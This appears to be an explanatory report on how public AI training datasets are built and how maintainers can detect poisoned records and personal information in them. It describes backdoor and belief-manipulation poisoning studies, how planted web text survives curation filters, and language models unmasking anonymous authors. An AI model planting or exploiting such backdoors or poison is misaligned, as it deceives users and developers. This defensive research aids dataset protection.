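# Detecting poisoned and privacy-sensitive records in public training datasets

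## How public training datasets are made and where records can be checked

A public training dataset is a collection of text, code, images or other material that anyone can download for free and use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Each item in it is called a record, such as a web page, a code file, a question with its answer, or an image with its caption. The largest datasets hold billions of records, too many for people to read, and some of those records are harmful. A poisoned record is one that someone added or altered to make a model trained on it behave in ways its developer did not intend. A privacy-sensitive record exposes personal information, meaning information that identifies a living person or relates to an identifiable one. Anyone who has a copy of a dataset can search it for both kinds before training, though the methods vary widely in how much they catch.

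### Who releases datasets and who trains on them

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which accompanies the EU's AI Act, counts a dataset as public if a third party compiled it and it is free and "readily downloadable as a whole or in predefined chunks". A dataset's maintainer is the person or group that assembles, documents and releases it. Maintainers include companies such as NVIDIA, research institutes such as the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and a great many individuals. Hugging Face, a company that runs a popular site for sharing models and data, hosts about a million datasets, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report.

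Most of the big text datasets draw on the same source, Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied web pages since 2007 and gives the copies away. Its home page, *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data*, reports a total of over 300 billion pages. Common Crawl's *September 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes one release, which holds 2.17 billion pages from two weeks of crawling.

Model developers use these datasets, and many use the same ones. *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2024) examined ten public datasets and listed models trained on them: Google's T5 was trained on a web dataset called C4, and the image generator Stable Diffusion on a version of the image-caption dataset LAION-2B-en. The paper also noted that maintainers usually describe how they built such datasets but not what the datasets contain. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues,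 2024) reported that C4 and two similar web datasets, RefinedWeb and Dolma, had each been downloaded between 100,000 and more than a million times.

Some datasets also reuse records from other datasets. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) explains that Marin, an open project that builds language models, draws on 152 datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Most of that volume comes from four organisations. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes Ai2's family of open language models, whose training data includes scientific preprints from a dataset called Proof-Pile-2. The makers of Proof-Pile-2 had taken those preprints from another dataset, RedPajama. A bad record in RedPajama can therefore be copied into Proof-Pile-2 and then into the training data for Olmo 3.

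EU rules now require developers of general-purpose models to name the large public datasets they trained on. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, failure to publish this information can lead to enforcement from 2 August 2026. A dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data used for one type of content, such as text or images, so many small datasets will be described only in general terms.

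### Pretraining data and fine-tuning data

Developers train a language model in stages, each with its own data. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of mostly unedited text. The Olmo 3 pretraining mix that Ettinger and colleagues released has 5.9 trillion tokens in 3.87 billion documents, and about three quarters of the tokens come from web pages. Fine-tuning then shapes how the model behaves, using instructions with good answers, pairs of better and worse answers, or problems with checkable solutions. Fine-tuning datasets are far smaller; Tulu 3 SFT, an instruction dataset that the Olmo team reused, has about two million records.

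The difference in size affects which checks a maintainer can run. Running a language model over two million short records is routine. *CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool for this kind of data that screens for passwords and other credentials, personal information and toxic text, and logs a reason for every rejection. At the scale of pretraining, maintainers mostly rely on checks that need very little computation per page.

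### Files and lists of addresses

Maintainers of most text datasets host the text itself as downloadable files. Everyone who downloads a given version gets the same bytes, so the results of a check on that version apply to every copy.

Image datasets are often distributed as lists of web addresses from which users download the images. LAION-2B-en, for instance, consists of about 2.3 billion English captions, each paired with the address of an image. A maintainer who inspects the images sees only what those addresses served that day, and whoever controls an address later can replace the image.

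Marin falls between the two. Its team publishes code that downloads each dataset from the original maintainer, usually at a fixed version, and does not republish the data. If the maintainer deletes a record, later users of the code no longer receive it. Held gives the example of the Stack v3, a code dataset that Hugging Face updates regularly as programmers ask to have their work removed. The drawback is that nobody can then rebuild the exact dataset an earlier model was trained on.

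### One web page on its way into a dataset

A dataset's curation pipeline is the sequence of steps that turns raw data into the released dataset. Suppose a gardener publishes a blog post about pruning roses. Below it, a reader leaves a phone number, and a bot posts forty words praising a brand of fertiliser, as it has on thousands of other pages.

**Crawl.** A crawler is a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. A site can list pages it does not want copied in a file called robots.txt, but crawlers can ignore it, and Longpre and colleagues point out that it has no legal force by itself. This file is the only check at this stage, and it concerns permission to copy. Common Crawl saves each page as the server sends it, before any scripts run. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that reader comments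 are generally present in these copies but the content of automated adverts is missing.

**Text extraction.** Software then strips out menus, footers and page code. Common Crawl offers a ready-made text version, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, got better models when they extracted the text themselves, because the ready-made version kept too much menu text. If a person and a bot both wrote on a page, extraction puts their words in one string of text, and later filters cannot treat them differently.

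**Language filter.** A small program estimates the probability that the page is in English. Penedo and colleagues kept pages that scored at least 0.65; *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a similar pipeline that keeps anything above 0.5. A page that scored 0.58 on both would pass only the second filter. In the pipeline that *FLUX* (2026) documents, this step removes 81% of all tokens. For Olmo 3 it removed only about 2.4% of pages, mainly because it ran near the end, after other filters had removed most pages. In both cases the score applies to the whole page and does not reflect what the page asserts.

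**Rule-based filters** drop pages from blocklisted sites, pages that are too short or too long, and pages with too many symbols, too much repetition or common spam phrases. Together with the language filter, they cut the Olmo 3 web collection from 252.6 billion pages to 38.8 billion. The length rule removed the most, about 40% of the starting pool. Adding ten digits and forty fluent words to a long post about roses barely changes any of the counts these filters use.

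A learned quality filter is a classifier, trained on examples of good and bad text, that gives each page a score. For Olmo 3, the good examples were collections of instructions, chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations, and the bad ones were a sample of ordinary web pages. A high score therefore means that a page resembles a helpful answer, and planted text can score highly too. Ettinger and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring 40% of pages in each topic and repeated the best ones up to seven times, so a harmful record that scores well may appear several times in training.

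**Duplicate removal.** Elazar and colleagues found that about half the records in RedPajama and LAION-2B-en were duplicates. Exact copies are easy to find because identical text produces the same hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content. For near-copies, most pipelines use MinHash. Penedo and colleagues split each page into overlapping runs of five words, computed 112 fingerprints from these runs, and arranged the fingerprints in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. If *s* is the number of runs the pages share divided by the number of distinct runs across both, the chance that they count as duplicates is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, or about 5% when *s* is 0.5, 77% at 0.75 and 99% at 0.85.

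These steps mostly miss the bot's comment because it sits on thousands of pages that otherwise have nothing in common, so the pages do not match. Ettinger and colleagues also searched for repeated passages inside pages, but only passages of 500 bytes or more, and forty words take up about half that. Among near-copies, they kept the most recently crawled version, so a lightly edited version of an old page replaces the original.

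**Release.** The maintainer publishes what is left. Some pipelines first include a step for personal information. *K2-V2* (2025) lists one for its web text, and Ettinger and colleagues used language models to remove 4.9% of a large pool of PDF documents because of personal information. Whether the phone number under the rose post stays in the dataset depends on whether the maintainer added such a step. There is no equivalent step for the fertiliser comment, since standard filters do not target adversarial text, as Graf and colleagues note. They estimate that a small share of planted comments gets through the whole pipeline.

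### Embeddings, classifiers and thresholds

Most detection methods that go beyond fixed rules start by turning each record into an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent the record. Similar records have embeddings that lie close together. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose the rose post becomes (0.9, 0.2), a post about tomatoes (0.8, 0.3), and a leaked file of usernames and passwords (0.1, 0.9). The two gardening posts are 0.14 apart, and the leaked file is more than 0.9 away from either.

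A classifier turns such numbers into a score for some property, using a rule learned from labelled examples. In this toy case, a classifier for leaked passwords could use the second number as its score, which gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The detector flags any record that scores above a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.5 flags only the leaked file, and lowering it to 0.25 also flags the record about tomatoes.

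Marin's pipeline uses an embedding model to sort documents into 40 topics and a separate scorer to sort them into five quality bands, with different thresholds for code, prose and mathematics.

Three figures describe how well a detector does at a given threshold. Take 100 records, of which 10 are bad, and a detector that flags 17:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad records | 8 | 2 | 10 |
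| Harmless records | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of bad records that the detector flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless records that it flags, here 9 out of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged records that are bad, here 8 out of 17, or 47%. More than half of the records that someone must review by hand are therefore harmless, even though the detector flags only 10% of harmless records.

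Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more bad records through. If the stricter setting flags 6 bad records and 2 harmless ones, precision rises to 75% and the false positive rate drops to about 2%, but the filter misses 4 bad records instead of 2. The topic classifier for Olmo 3 shows the same tradeoff in a real system. On a test set of 20,000 pages, 89% of the pages it labelled as adult content were adult content, but it found only 58% of all the adult pages, even though none had been written to fool it.

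### The case for checking before training, and its limits

Deleting a record from a dataset costs almost nothing, but Graf and colleagues warn that removing the effects of pretraining data from a finished model may require training it again from scratch. According to the Olmo 3 accounts, filtering the 252.6 billion web pages cost about $11,300 in computing time, while training the 32-billion-parameter model would cost about $2.75 million at market prices. Heavier checks would cost more than those filters did, but could still cost far less than retraining.

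The other advantage is that a maintainer who removes a record protects everyone who later downloads the dataset, including small teams that lack the resources to inspect it themselves. Copies downloaded earlier still contain the record.

However, the maintainer usually has to search before any model has been trained on the data, so there is no odd behaviour to trace back to it. The maintainer also does not know how teams will train on the data. One team may drop a record that another repeats seven times, and a third may mix it with data the maintainer has never seen.

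A labelled set of bad records is the hardest missing resource for maintainers to obtain. Pipelines can very reliably remove some unwanted text when maintainers have a copy to match against. Marin's pipeline, for example, deletes any document that shares a run of 13 words with the tests used to grade models, which removed 13.66 billion tokens. Maintainers have no copy of future poisoned text, and because open projects publish their filters, an attacker can test the text against them before planting it.

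## What counts as a poisoned record

To label poisoned records, a maintainer first needs a rule for which records count. By the usual definition, a record is poisoned if someone added or altered it with the intent of changing how a model behaves. Researchers who run experiments tend to go by the record's effect on a model trained on it. Screening software can only examine the record's content. These three tests often identify different records.

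### Intent, effect and content

Most definitions of a poisoned record start with intent, which separates sabotage from the ordinary mistakes in any large dataset. Intent is also the hardest test to apply, because a reader can't tell from a file why somebody wrote it. Two people can post the same sentence, one because they believe it and the other to influence a chatbot, and the records will be identical.

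A record's effect is easier to measure, at least in a laboratory, where a researcher can train one model with a set of records and another without it. But the effect depends on the rest of the dataset. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers. Every request for a list mentioned a user named Michael, and the lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 similar lists, written without the German instruction for users with other names or no name. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael, and to none of the others.

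Their proposed explanation is that in the first dataset the name and the number task always appear together, so training has no basis for linking German to the name. The clean lists show the same task without the name, and this contrast ties the German to Michael. A maintainer who tested the suspicious lists alone would have found them harmless, but they would have become harmful once mixed with clean ones.

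Content is the only evidence that a maintainer always has, but the number lists show that poison can have no visible sign, and false content is also common in honest data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared Python code from a service that produces faulty code on purpose with ordinary code from a public collection called The Stack. Among files that used Python's standard library, 3.4% of the deliberately faulty ones and 3.8% of the ordinary ones referred to something that does not exist in the library.

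Intent is still the best basis for a definition, because the other two tests would count many innocent mistakes as attacks or miss attacks that work only under certain conditions. But a detector cannot observe intent, so some cases are hard to settle.

### Hard cases

An annotator who misreads a handwritten 1 and labels it 7 creates a wrong record, but not a poisoned one, and one such error will do little harm. Systematic errors, however, can do as much damage as an attack. Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier on data that included 500 digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label 7. The classifier read other digits with a patch as 7s only 9.8% of the time, but this rose to 60.5% after the team added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch. The team added the patch deliberately, but a scanner that left a white mark on one badly labelled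 batch would produce the same records and the same faulty classifier.

**Spam** is usually aimed at people. A bot that praises a fertiliser under a post about roses is presumably trying to reach gardeners, so its comment is unwanted but isn't poison. The same comment would be poison if the manufacturer posted it to make chatbots recommend its brand. A maintainer cannot tell from the page which purpose the comment had, and a model would learn the same thing from it in either case.

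Political propaganda raises the same problem because, as Graf and colleagues point out, networks of automated accounts were spreading it to human readers long before language models existed. It is also riskier to remove, since a filter that deleted every one-sided political text would delete much of what people sincerely write about politics. A claim's repetition across thousands of unrelated pages is better evidence of manipulation than its content.

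Some artists cloak their images before posting them, using programs such as Glaze and Nightshade to make small changes that interfere with what a model learns. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier research found that fewer than 100 Nightshade images can corrupt what the image generator Stable Diffusion XL produces for a given prompt, but such protections weaken if developers adapt their training or enlarge the images first. An artist who uses Nightshade intends to change the model, so the image is a poisoned record, however good the artist's reasons. Removing it may suit both sides, because the artist did not want it in the dataset either.

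A crawler tarpit is software that answers crawlers with an endless maze of generated pages. These pages fail the test of intent because the tarpit's operator wants to use up the crawler's time and bandwidth, and any effect on a model is a side effect. Two well-known tarpits, Nepenthes and Iocaine, appeared in January 2025. When Zhang and colleagues crawled an ordinary test site, they reached the end after 395 requests. A copy of Iocaine still had 5,053 addresses left to visit when they stopped after 1,500 requests. Poison Fountain, a web service launched in December 2025, has a different purpose. It serves crawlers readable text and code with deliberate errors, which its developer describes as poisoned training data.

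### Kinds of poison

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a classification of attacks from the US standards agency, lists backdoor, targeted and availability poisoning. It also lists model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the model itself, which a dataset maintainer cannot check. Belief manipulation is a useful addition for language models, though researchers often study it separately.

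A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns to show only when the input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal it. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, an image pattern or a topic. In the German experiment, it was the name Michael.

Targeted errors affect one task or subject and need no secret phrase. *PoisonForge* (2026) describes a test in which 10 poisoned examples, 1% of a fine-tuning dataset, were meant to bias a single text-generation task. The attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which a poisoned model shows the planted behaviour, averaged 38.8% across 12 models. The models' scores on three standard benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the originals.

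Belief manipulation changes what a model asserts or recommends, such as which of two car makers it prefers. The attacker wants to influence the people who will later ask the model for advice. General degradation, which NIST calls availability poisoning, makes a model less useful overall. Poison Fountain's faulty code appears to be an attempt at this.

One record can belong to more than one of these kinds, because "backdoor" describes when a behaviour appears and the other terms describe what the behaviour is. For example, a phrase that makes a model produce gibberish is a backdoor that also degrades the model. Researchers have used this example to measure how little poisoned data an attack needs.

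### How few records can matter

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough, regardless of the dataset's size.

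The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In the main comparison, each model received about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. A successful attack would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

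They measured this by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, and they counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

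The pattern also held for other behaviours. The team continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger would switch its output from English to German, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to do the same, raising the attack success rate above 80% took 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

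Nobody has shown that the result extends to a dataset the size of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, which has more than 20 times as many tokens as the largest dataset in the experiment. If it did, an attacker would need about one poisoned document in 15 million. The planted behaviours were also simple, and a more complicated behaviour may require more examples.

Souly and colleagues also did not put their models through realistic post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They simulated it by training models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. 100 such examples cut the attack success rate to below 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a longer run cut it almost to zero for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer unaware of a backdoor might not have any examples that did so.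 Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, later found that a backdoor could survive ordinary post-training and work on over 90% of test prompts when poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. In a single run with 2,500 documents and a less effective trigger, the backdoor worked on only 1.4%.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that the success of a different fine-tuning attack depended on the share of poisoned records rather than their number. In the German number experiment, adding clean data made the attack stronger. A maintainer therefore cannot assume that a tiny share of poison is harmless, and there is no known count below which every attack fails.

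### From a web comment to a trained model

Souly and colleagues put their poisoned documents straight into the training data. Text planted on the web has to get through a curation pipeline first. Graf and colleagues developed a method called HALFLIFE to estimate how often planted text does. The method multiplies three probabilities: that a page can contain text written by outsiders, that this text survives extraction, and that the page then passes the filters.

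For the first, they examined 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then worked on saved copies of pages, replacing the real comments with short questions and answers that averaged 37.5 words. The extraction software used for Olmo 3 kept 71.9% of the planted text. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed the rule-based filters, 40.4% of those passed the language filters, and 47.1% of those passed the quality filter. Multiplied together, the three filtering figures give 5.5%. The full estimate is:

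0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Out of a million crawled pages, about 34,000 would have comments, 24,400 would still contain planted text after extraction, and 1,340 would end up in the dataset. By comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the dataset behind Olmo 3. At a survival rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages to get 250 documents into a dataset.

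The 0.13% is the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page succeeds, not the share of any dataset that is poisoned. It describes only one pipeline, and it may be too high because some websites block automated comments in ways that a saved page does not show. Pages with planted comments passed the filters 5.5% of the time, close to the 7.2% for pages with their original comments, so the filters did little to remove planted text in particular.

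Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues tested this step separately and found that rewriting removed gibberish and similarly unnatural poison but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims in belief-manipulation text.

To see whether such text would affect a model, the team trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data with controlled amounts of poison. The planted text favoured one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's choice than to the same statement with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score 50%. The largest model scored as follows, with the change from a clean model in brackets:

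| Poison as a share of training tokens | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% (+11.2) | 53.6% (+2.3) |
| 0.01% | 71.2% (+18.7) | 54.6% (+3.3) |
| 0.1% | 71.5% (+19.0) | 54.0% (+2.6) |

Instruction tuning on clean data removed most of the effect. The remaining shifts of two to three points may be partly due to chance, since the test used only 20 held-out statements per pair of companies. Smaller models kept more of the bias. In a 65-million-parameter model trained with 0.1% poison, the shift fell from 18.6 points to 7.4.

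These results come from poison written as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. The version without speaker labels looked more like an ordinary comment. At the 0.1% rate, it moved the largest model by 18.2 points before instruction tuning but had no measurable effect afterwards. For the largest model, even the 0.001% rate comes to about 520,000 tokens of poison, more than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment contained.

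### Poison in real datasets

Those experiments used poison that the researchers made themselves, but Zhang and colleagues looked for the output of tools that other people had already put online. They searched the Common Crawl releases from January to June 2026 for eight web addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as serving output from tarpits or poisoning services.

The team found 564 distinct documents. Of these, 495 came from Nepenthes and 55 from a blogger's tarpit, so only 14, all from Poison Fountain, are poison by the test of intent. The count is tiny next to the billions of pages in those releases, but it covers only addresses the team knew about. Another 4,353 documents came from two sites run by Iocaine's developer, which the team counted separately because none of the Reddit posts had disclosed them.

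They also searched part of FineWeb, a public dataset built from Common Crawl, and found one page from Nepenthes among more than 443 million documents. Nepenthes generates text with a Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word based on the few words before it. The text has the rhythm of English but no meaning, as in the phrase "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas". FineWeb's language filter gave the page a 98.5% probability of being English.

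The team collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain to find out what else curation might let through. Three researchers checked a sample by hand and found at least one defect in 66.5% of its code files and 69.6% of its text documents. One code file skipped a value when it was present and tried to save it when it was missing. A sports report mentioned a baseball team called the Fort Worth Astros, which does not exist.

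They then ran the code through the filters used to build the training data for StarCoder2, a code model. The filters kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain files and 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files. Of the Poison Fountain files that passed and were checked by hand, 65.2% were defective, almost the same share as before filtering. This test assumes that someone uploads the faulty code to a public code repository, since StarCoder2's data comes from such repositories and not from web crawls.

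The results for text varied a great deal between the pipelines for FineWeb, C4 and a third web dataset, DCLM-baseline. The table shows the share of each kind of text that they kept:

| | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages (generator trained on web text) | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
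| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The low figures do not mean that a pipeline recognised the poison. The DCLM-baseline pipeline removes nearly everything, including 98.8% of the documents already in FineWeb. Most of the Poison Fountain text that the pipelines removed failed a rule requiring most words in a document to contain a letter. Technical writing often breaks that rule because it contains many symbols and numbers, and the rule removed genuine documentation even more often than it removed Poison Fountain text.

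Poison Fountain's intent and errors are clear, but its effect is unknown because nobody has yet reported the results of training a model on its output. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested the same filters on three published attacks that other researchers had already shown to affect models. The share of poisoned records that passed was always within 6.4 percentage points of the share of their clean counterparts that passed.

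### Why quality filters do not test truth

Most rule-based filters measure form, such as how sentences end or whether a code file has valid syntax. Poison Fountain's code had valid syntax 99.7% of the time. In another test, Zhang and colleagues copied the page layout of the blogger's tarpit and filled it with meaningless generated text. FineWeb's pipeline kept 91.9% of these pages when the paragraphs ended in punctuation and 16.4% when they did not.

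Learned quality filters have a similar weakness. The FineWeb-Edu classifier, which rates how educational a page is, gave Poison Fountain text an average score of 1.21, compared with 1.14 for ordinary FineWeb pages. Most of the Poison Fountain text imitates technical documentation, which probably explains the higher score. DCLM-baseline's classifier, applied without the rest of the pipeline, scored 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text above its threshold for keeping a page, compared with 11.2% of genuine English web pages.

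To check whether a record is true, someone has to look outside it, by running the code or looking up the baseball team, which takes far more work per record than counting symbols. Language models are not yet an easy substitute. The team gave six models the same instructions as the human checkers and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the humans' agreement with one another was 0.92.

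Even a perfect fact-checker would be a poor poison filter. It would flag novels, jokes and old news reports, which contain many false statements but which a maintainer may have good reasons to keep. It would also miss some poison that contains nothing it could refute. For example, one of the texts that Graf and colleagues planted called Citroën a better brand than Renault for rough country roads, an opinion an honest reviewer might hold.

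## What counts as a privacy-sensitive record

Engineers and lawmakers use definitions of privacy-sensitive records that only partly overlap, even though these records should be easier to define than poisoned ones. Whether a record is poisoned depends on why someone wrote it, but a record can expose a person without anyone intending it to. The phone number under the rose post, for example, points to its owner whatever the reason for posting it.

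### Identifiers, combinations, sensitive facts and credentials

A direct identifier is a value that points to one person, such as a passport number, an email address or a phone number. Engineers often use "personally identifiable information" (PII) to mean direct identifiers, because many of them have a recognisable format that software can search for. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) presents a detector for 12 categories, including bank account numbers, patient numbers and IP addresses, which locate a device on the internet.

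Details that are harmless on their own can also identify someone when combined. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Sweeney's well-known estimate that postcode, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of the US population. The figure is so high because eighty years of birth dates and two genders give about 58,400 combinations, so in a postcode with 10,000 residents, most people have a combination that nobody else there shares.

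Some facts identify nobody but can do serious harm once a reader connects them to a person. In European law, *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* lists several kinds: ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership, genetic and biometric data, health, sex life and sexual orientation. A maintainer cannot find these records by topic alone, because a search for disease names would mostly return encyclopaedia articles and medical research.

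Credentials are secrets that give access to an account or a system, such as passwords and the keys programs use to log in to online services. A leaked key may not identify anyone, so it may fall outside a legal definition of personal information, but a stranger who finds it may be able to read everything in the account. Its owner can replace it, unlike a birth date or a diagnosis. Maintainers have good reason to search for credentials as well as personal information, as the CuratorKIT tool does.

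### PII, personal data and publicly available information

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, defines "personal data" as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". This is much broader than a list of identifiers. The sentence "our mayor has diabetes" is personal data, and also health data, even though it contains no number or address for software to match.

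A person is identifiable if someone could work out who they are, directly or indirectly, by means that people are reasonably likely to use. Under the regulation's preamble, judging which means are likely involves considering the cost, the time needed and the technology available. People therefore remain identifiable after their names are replaced with codes if someone could use other information to reverse the step. The European Union's definition excludes companies and the dead, but it applies whether or not the information is already public. The law generally bans processing sensitive data, with several exceptions, including one for data that the person concerned has "manifestly made public".

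The EU's definition of personal data has recently been in dispute. In September 2025, the EU's highest court ruled that data in which codes replace names can count as personal under certain circumstances. Two months later, the European Commission proposed revising the definition for such data, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the existing definition. Negotiations over the final text are still to come.

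California uses a similarly broad definition but makes a large exception. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2025), a proposal to amend the state's main consumer privacy law, treats anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular person or household as personal information. It excludes "publicly available" information, and truthful information on a matter of public concern that a business obtained lawfully.

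Information is publicly available if it comes from lawfully open government records, or if a business reasonably believes that the person concerned or widely distributed media lawfully made it public. The exception also covers information that someone told another person without restricting the audience, if the recipient then publishes it. The bill would have deleted this last part, but it stalled in committee in August 2026, so that part remains in force. A separate section of the state's code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, also exempts lawfully open government records.

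The phone number under the rose post is therefore personal data in Europe, but probably not personal information in California, because its owner put it on an open page. People in many countries can download a public dataset, so a maintainer cannot just adopt one country's list. *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora* (Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues, 2023) draws on definitions from several countries and sorts personal information by type and level of risk.

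### Five difficult records

**A company's phone number** is not personal data under the GDPR, whose preamble explicitly excludes companies' contact details. But a plumber who works alone may use one mobile number for customers and family, and business and private numbers look the same. By design, Hsu and Berlin's model flags business numbers and leaves the user to decide what to do with them, while OpenAI's Privacy Filter looks only for private ones.

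A politician's home address is personal data in Europe, because the definition has no exception for public figures. In California, the same address may be exempt if it comes from a public register of candidates. A stalker could still use an exempt address, so a maintainer may want to remove it even where the law does not require it.

Hsu and Berlin label a number as a card number if the text presents it as one, even if it fails the card checksum and so cannot be a working card number as written. To run the check, software doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds the results to the remaining digits. The total must be a multiple of 10. The number 1234-5678-9012-3456 gives 64 and fails, but they still label it if the text presents it as a card number. The number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30 and passes, but they do not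 label it if the text calls it an order number. Validity rules differ between countries, and a later step can apply them more reliably. Relying on context also seems sensible for privacy, because a real card number with one mistyped digit still reveals the other fifteen.

Context gives little help with an unexplained code. The AI4Privacy benchmark labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although the sentence doesn't mention a passport and the code could equally be a ticket number. Hsu and Berlin's definitions require some supporting evidence, so they drop the label. For the same reason, they also drop 756.0754.6599.08 in another sentence, although it has the format of a Swiss social security number and a Swiss reader might recognise it at once.

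A story can identify someone without naming them. For example, a post might describe a surgeon who left an island's only hospital in 2019, after a divorce, and now breeds alpacas. It contains no identifier, so a search for number formats would find nothing, but any of the surgeon's former neighbours could say who it is about. The post is personal data under the GDPR if someone is reasonably likely to use the means of identifying the surgeon.

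### Naming people from text alone

Until recently, identifying a stranger from a story like this took a skilled investigator several hours. Lermen and colleagues tested whether a language model with web search could do the same. They summarised the posts of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, then removed names, account handles and personal links. The model searched the web for the person behind each summary. It correctly identified 226, or 67%, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

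The rate is probably lower for careful users, because people who link to their LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide. The team also tried a more realistic case, a public set of interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had already partly redacted. Among 33 scientists who talked about their past research, the model appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly. The researchers judged these matches by hand and could not fully verify them.

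Newer models can sometimes identify who wrote an anonymous text without searching the web. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. Their largest test used 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, and only one team member, a former programme co-chair of the conference, had access to them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them. It also gave the correct username for 31% of recent Reddit comments.

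These rates do not apply to everyone, because the models do best with people whose writing they have probably seen often in training. An earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, identified none of the 91 stories by authors it did not know, and none of the Reddit accounts that had not posted in the same forum before. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++, but only 13% in one about anthropology. For people who write a lot, the model's stated confidence makes its guesses more dangerous, since Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it put its confidence at 25% or more on the public texts.

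A maintainer therefore cannot make text anonymous just by deleting its identifiers. Someone's signed blog posts may also help a model recognise that person's unsigned writing elsewhere, even if each post is harmless by itself. If cost and available technology determine who is identifiable, the legal definition of personal data arguably covers more text than it did in 2016, because a search now takes minutes and costs a few dollars.

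### Publication in one setting and reuse in another

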